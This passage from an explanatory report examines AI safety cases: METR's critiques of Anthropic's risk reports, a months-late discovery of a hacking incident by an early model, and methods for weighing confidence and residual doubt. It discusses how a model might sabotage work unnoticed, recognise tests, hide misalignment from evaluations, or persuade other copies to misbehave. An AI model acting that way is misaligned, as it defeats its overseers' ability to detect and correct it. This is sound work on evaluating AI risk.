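METR also asked what would count against Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic never said how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would contradict its view that the model had no dangerous goals. METR (2026) reviewed the first version of the report it received and asked Anthropic to state which abilities sabotage would require, ideally in claims that tests could refute. Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped that objection along with seven others.

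METR said it would have been less confident in its overall agreement if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence against careless or obvious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence against sabotage, because successful sabotage might go unnoticed for a long time. This evidence also came too late to support the decision to release the model.

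The value of a clean record depends on how thoroughly people have looked for incidents. The fourth of Anthropic's hacking incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, before the model's release. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. The incident happened in a test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote in March. But nobody knew about it for seven months, including the people relying on the model's good record.

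Two months later, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. It examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's main evidence was the survey of 16 employees, which asked whether modest improvements to the software around the model could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero. Even if all 16 were right, the survey could support only an upper limit of 50%, which is far above "very low".

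METR also found a gap in the logic. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but partial automation might be dangerous too. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Further tests of whether the model could replace a researcher wouldn't close this gap.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. The absence of reports is better evidence here than it was for sabotage, because someone who had automated a field of research, unlike a saboteur, would often have reason to announce it rather than hide it.

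Readers can't always check a reviewer's reasons. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to tell readers about the removal. A reviewer of another safety case can count METR's agreement as indirect support, but can't accept the underlying claims as if the evidence were public.

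### Recording what remains in doubt

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. "The agent may have recognised the test" is a defeater for a claim based on a clean test result. In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the writer first argues that the safety case is logically sound. Challengers then look for defeaters, and the developer answers each one by changing the system or the argument. Any that nobody can remove stay in the document as residual doubts, with a reason for tolerating them.

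In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this method on part of the cyber template. They wanted to know how confident a reader should be in the top claim, which is separate from any probability within the claim. If a forecaster says it will be sunny tomorrow, and such forecasts have been right 95% of the time, the 95% describes the reliability of the forecasts, not the weather. Similarly, a developer can be 80% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million.

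One study found that high confidence in a safety case is very hard to reach. The part of the case it examined had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in that part, a reader would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. If the components were independent and the reader were 95% confident in each, overall confidence would be only 70%. A complete safety case has many more components. Separate arguments for the same claim could raise confidence, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

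The inputs are also mostly judgements. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models simulate a panel of experts, so that other people can repeat the estimate and inspect the reasoning. This would not necessarily make the estimate more accurate, because the models may share blind spots. That is especially worrying when the question is whether a similar model is deceiving its testers.

A single number can also hide where the doubt comes from. Suppose the billing company is 95% confident in each of its first three claims, in their accepted or bounded form, while reasonable people might give the assumption about hidden flaws anything from 70% to 99%. If the four are independent, multiplying them gives an overall confidence of between 60% and 85%. That spread comes from the assumption, so an executive who sees only "about 75%" can't tell that a better audit would help far more than another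 thousand test sessions. Barrett and colleagues found quantification difficult but thought attempting it improves a safety case. That seems right if developers use the numbers, along with the effort each doubt would take to address, to decide which doubts to work on first.

Anthropic states its confidence in words instead of numbers, which avoids false precision. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) says it is "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It supports this with four narrower claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". A reviewer still has to ask how this evidence combines. As with the two audits discussed earlier, the claims add up to strong evidence only if they are likely to fail separately, and a form of misalignment that current methods can't detect would go unnoticed both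 in Anthropic's experience with earlier models and in its assessment of the new ones.

### Do safety cases encourage motivated reasoning?

Ryan Greenblatt thinks that writing a safety case is bad for researchers' judgement because they have to argue that a model is safe. He would rather developers wrote risk reports, which set out the evidence without requiring a reassuring conclusion. He also worries that people will spend time on tests that could support a safety case if they went well but wouldn't change anyone's plans if they went badly.

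Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Working on them made him take seriously the possibility that a model has a flaw that is too rare to show up in tests but appears in use, and that one copy of the model might then persuade the others to misbehave. But he also prefers risk reports for now, because they take less work and don't require developers to convince everyone that a model is safe.

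Changing the name won't remove the bias. The document that METR criticised in May was called a risk report, and its main survey was still biased towards a reassuring answer. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five of the 16 employees at first gave more worrying answers than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Four then gave the reassuring answer. The fifth never answered directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, although it had only summaries of the conversations.

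This kind of bias can arise without dishonesty, because people check surprising answers more carefully than expected ones, and a developer preparing a release expects good news. Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning outside challengers to find flaws. The August discovery of the January break-in suggests that even the prospect of outside scrutiny can help. Developers can also reduce the bias by deciding before a test what result would make them withdraw a claim, and by having someone other than the writer give the verdicts. In the survey, Anthropic could have followed up with the 11 employees who gave reassuring answers as well, to ask what they had meant.
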